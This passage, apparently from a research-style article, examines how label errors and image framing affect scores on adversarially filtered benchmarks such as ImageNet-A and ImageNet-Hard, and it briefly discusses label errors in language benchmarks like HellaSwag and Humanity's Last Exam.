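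Wrong labels cap the score of a model that always names the right object. If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, the cap is 90%, and a model can exceed it only by giving some of the same wrong answers. PE-core G, which scores 92.6%, would have to match at least a quarter of the wrong labels. If the error rate is 5.8%, the cap is 94.2%, and PE-core G could reach its score without matching any. The audits are too imprecise to show which error rate is closer to the truth.

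### Backgrounds, small objects and framing

Li and colleagues suspected that ImageNet-A is hard largely because of its backgrounds, which are often cluttered, unusual or much larger than the object. They first tried object detectors, programs that locate objects before classifying them. ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network related to ResNet, scored 5.9% as an ordinary classifier and 7.4% with larger input images. It scored 22.3% as part of a detector.

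Cropping the photographs by hand helped even more:

| Classifier | Full photographs | Cropped to the object | Share of errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (the target) | 0.0% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% | 26% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 38.0% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 27% |

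(AdvProp adds artificially altered images to the training.)

ResNet-50, the target, gains about as much from cropping as the other networks do, so these backgrounds make the images harder for all of them. Cropping also enlarges the object. When Li and colleagues removed the background but kept the object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 scored 16.9%, so about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background and a third from enlarging the object.

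Classifiers still did poorly on ImageNet-A-Plus, where the background takes up a normal share of the picture. ResNet-50 was bound to score zero because Li and colleagues had removed every image it recognised. But ResNeXt-101 and EfficientNet-B7, which they did not use as filters, scored 13.4% and 36.3%. Unusual poses, hidden parts and similar problems are therefore also hard for other models.

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied framing by showing six classifiers 324 versions of each image, at 36 scales and nine positions. They counted an image as correct if the classifier got any version right. This is weak evidence of performance on ImageNet-A, because 324 independent guesses among 200 classes would include the right one about 80% of the time. Results from the 36 most useful versions are more informative, because 36 guesses would include the right class only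 about 17% of the time.

| Classifier | ImageNet, one view | ImageNet-A, one view | ImageNet-A, any of 36 views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 1.4% | 47.5% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 2.7% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 55.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 68.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 97.2% |

With one view, ResNet-50 does worse than three classifiers that are weaker on ImageNet. With 36 views, it beats all three by at least 8 points. The filter therefore seems to have selected failures that depend on the picture's framing, more than objects ResNet-50 cannot recognise at all. ResNet-50 still trails ViT-B/32, which is equally accurate on ImageNet, by almost 13 points.

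Using a single enlarged view of the centre of each image raises accuracy on ImageNet-A by about 15 points for both ResNet-50 (to 14.6%) and ViT-B/32 (to 24.7%). Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could improve on this benchmark by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms. CLIP does not benefit from the enlarged view, perhaps because it already recognises small objects well or needs some background to identify them.

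Guo's comparison of filtering models also suggests that different models fail for some of the same reasons. The object typically covers only 17% to 24% of the area in the correctly labelled pictures that remain, whichever of the eight models does the filtering. CLIP and DINOv2 therefore select pictures with small objects, as ResNet-50 does, although they fail on fewer images.

Later models may have a further advantage because of the kinds of errors they make. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 models by severity. They classed confusion between similar species as minor, and errors not explained by any common cause as severe. At equal ImageNet accuracy, models trained on more data made fewer severe errors. Most confusions among ImageNet-A's 200 classes are serious mistakes, so part of SigLIP-B/16's large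 lead over a ResNet-50 with the same ImageNet accuracy could come from this difference rather than from a target penalty.

### ImageNet-Hard

Taesiri and colleagues then built a new test set from images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in all 324 versions. They started with 13,925 images from seven ImageNet-style collections and removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". The first author flagged 3,133 more as doubtful. After three students reviewed all of these and 38 others reviewed 50 each, the researchers removed 2,280. They also dropped 370 images from classes with overlapping meanings, which left 10,980.

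On the set filtered against CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP scores 1.9% and ResNet-50 scores 14.7%. The two models are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet, but CLIP leads by 71 points on ImageNet-A, which was filtered against ResNet-50. Each model scores lower than the other on the set filtered against it, which is consistent with filtering putting the target model at a disadvantage. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which has the same architecture as CLIP but different training data, scores 15.6% on the CLIP-filtered set, so most of CLIP's disadvantage does not extend to it.

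Wrong labels complicate this comparison. Taesiri and colleagues estimated from a manual inspection that 14.7% of the labels were still wrong. Guo found a much higher rate. About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, and the newer annotations from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* covered 5,464 of these images. For 32% of them, none of ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers was correct. One annotator judged 41% of 143 images from other sources to be mislabelled.

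ResNet-50's lead over CLIP may partly reflect these errors, because ImageNet-trained models can learn the habits of ImageNet's labellers. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites earlier evidence that high-capacity models tend to reproduce systematic label errors. In Guo's results, BEiTv2-Large gave the original label for 50.8% of the 697 images in which the new annotators found no object from any ImageNet class. Random guessing would match the original label 0.1% of the time. The annotators may have missed some objects, but that is unlikely to explain so many matches.

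### Scores after correction

Corrected labels raise the scores of some kinds of model more than others. On ImageNet itself, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports gains of 5 to 6 points for three multimodal language models, including GPT-5.4, which rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. Supervised models gain at most 1.2 points, and the best of them, EVA-02, gains almost nothing. The original labels therefore made the language models look further behind than they were. (The new labels also accept any of several objects in a picture, which helps every model.)

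Guo removed the ImageNet-Hard images that contained no ImageNet class and rescored the models on the rest, accepting an answer only if the new annotators had found that class in the image. The best model, BEiTv2-Large, rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those previously marked correct. No model in the top ten moved more than two places.

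The comparison between families changed more. Guo predicted each model's score on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard from its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On average, 22 CLIP-like models scored 12.5 points below this prediction with the original labels and 8.4 points below it with corrected labels, so wrong labels caused about a third of the original shortfall. The rest could include a target penalty, since the builders had filtered the set against CLIP.

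Nobody has made an equally good comparison for ImageNet-A. Guo's correction raised the best model's score on a sample from 91.5% to 91.9%, but it relied on the AI judges, which had missed almost all the errors the human annotator found.

Another of Guo's experiments suggests that label errors cause progress to be underestimated more than overestimated. It used 5,735 validation images, each misclassified by at least 50 of the 66 ImageNet-trained classifiers. The 36 models with other kinds of training averaged 22% accuracy on these images. They averaged 44% on the 444 of these images that two separate relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. Some of the difference may be because the confirmed images are clearer, but about half of the 36 models' errors on the full group were on images with wrong labels.

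### Wrong answers in language benchmarks

The main risk in HellaSwag is that an ending labelled wrong makes sense. Workers replaced many of these endings, and people scored 95.6% on the finished test. GPT-4 scored 95.3%, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress against human judgement.

*Humanity's Last Exam* has open questions whose recorded answers may be wrong. Roughly 19% of contributors' attempts passed its model filter. If 2% of the attempts had a wrong recorded answer and the models matched none of them, about 11% of the questions that passed would have wrong answers. Expert review should lower this share, but the questions are so specialised that a reviewer may not be able to check the answer independently.

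If a new model often gives a benchmark's wrong recorded answers to open-ended questions, it has probably seen those questions before. A model that solves a problem correctly will usually give a different answer from the recorded one, and a model that makes its own mistake is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number or name. This test would be much less reliable for ImageNet, where classifiers can learn systematic labelling errors from the training set without seeing any test image.
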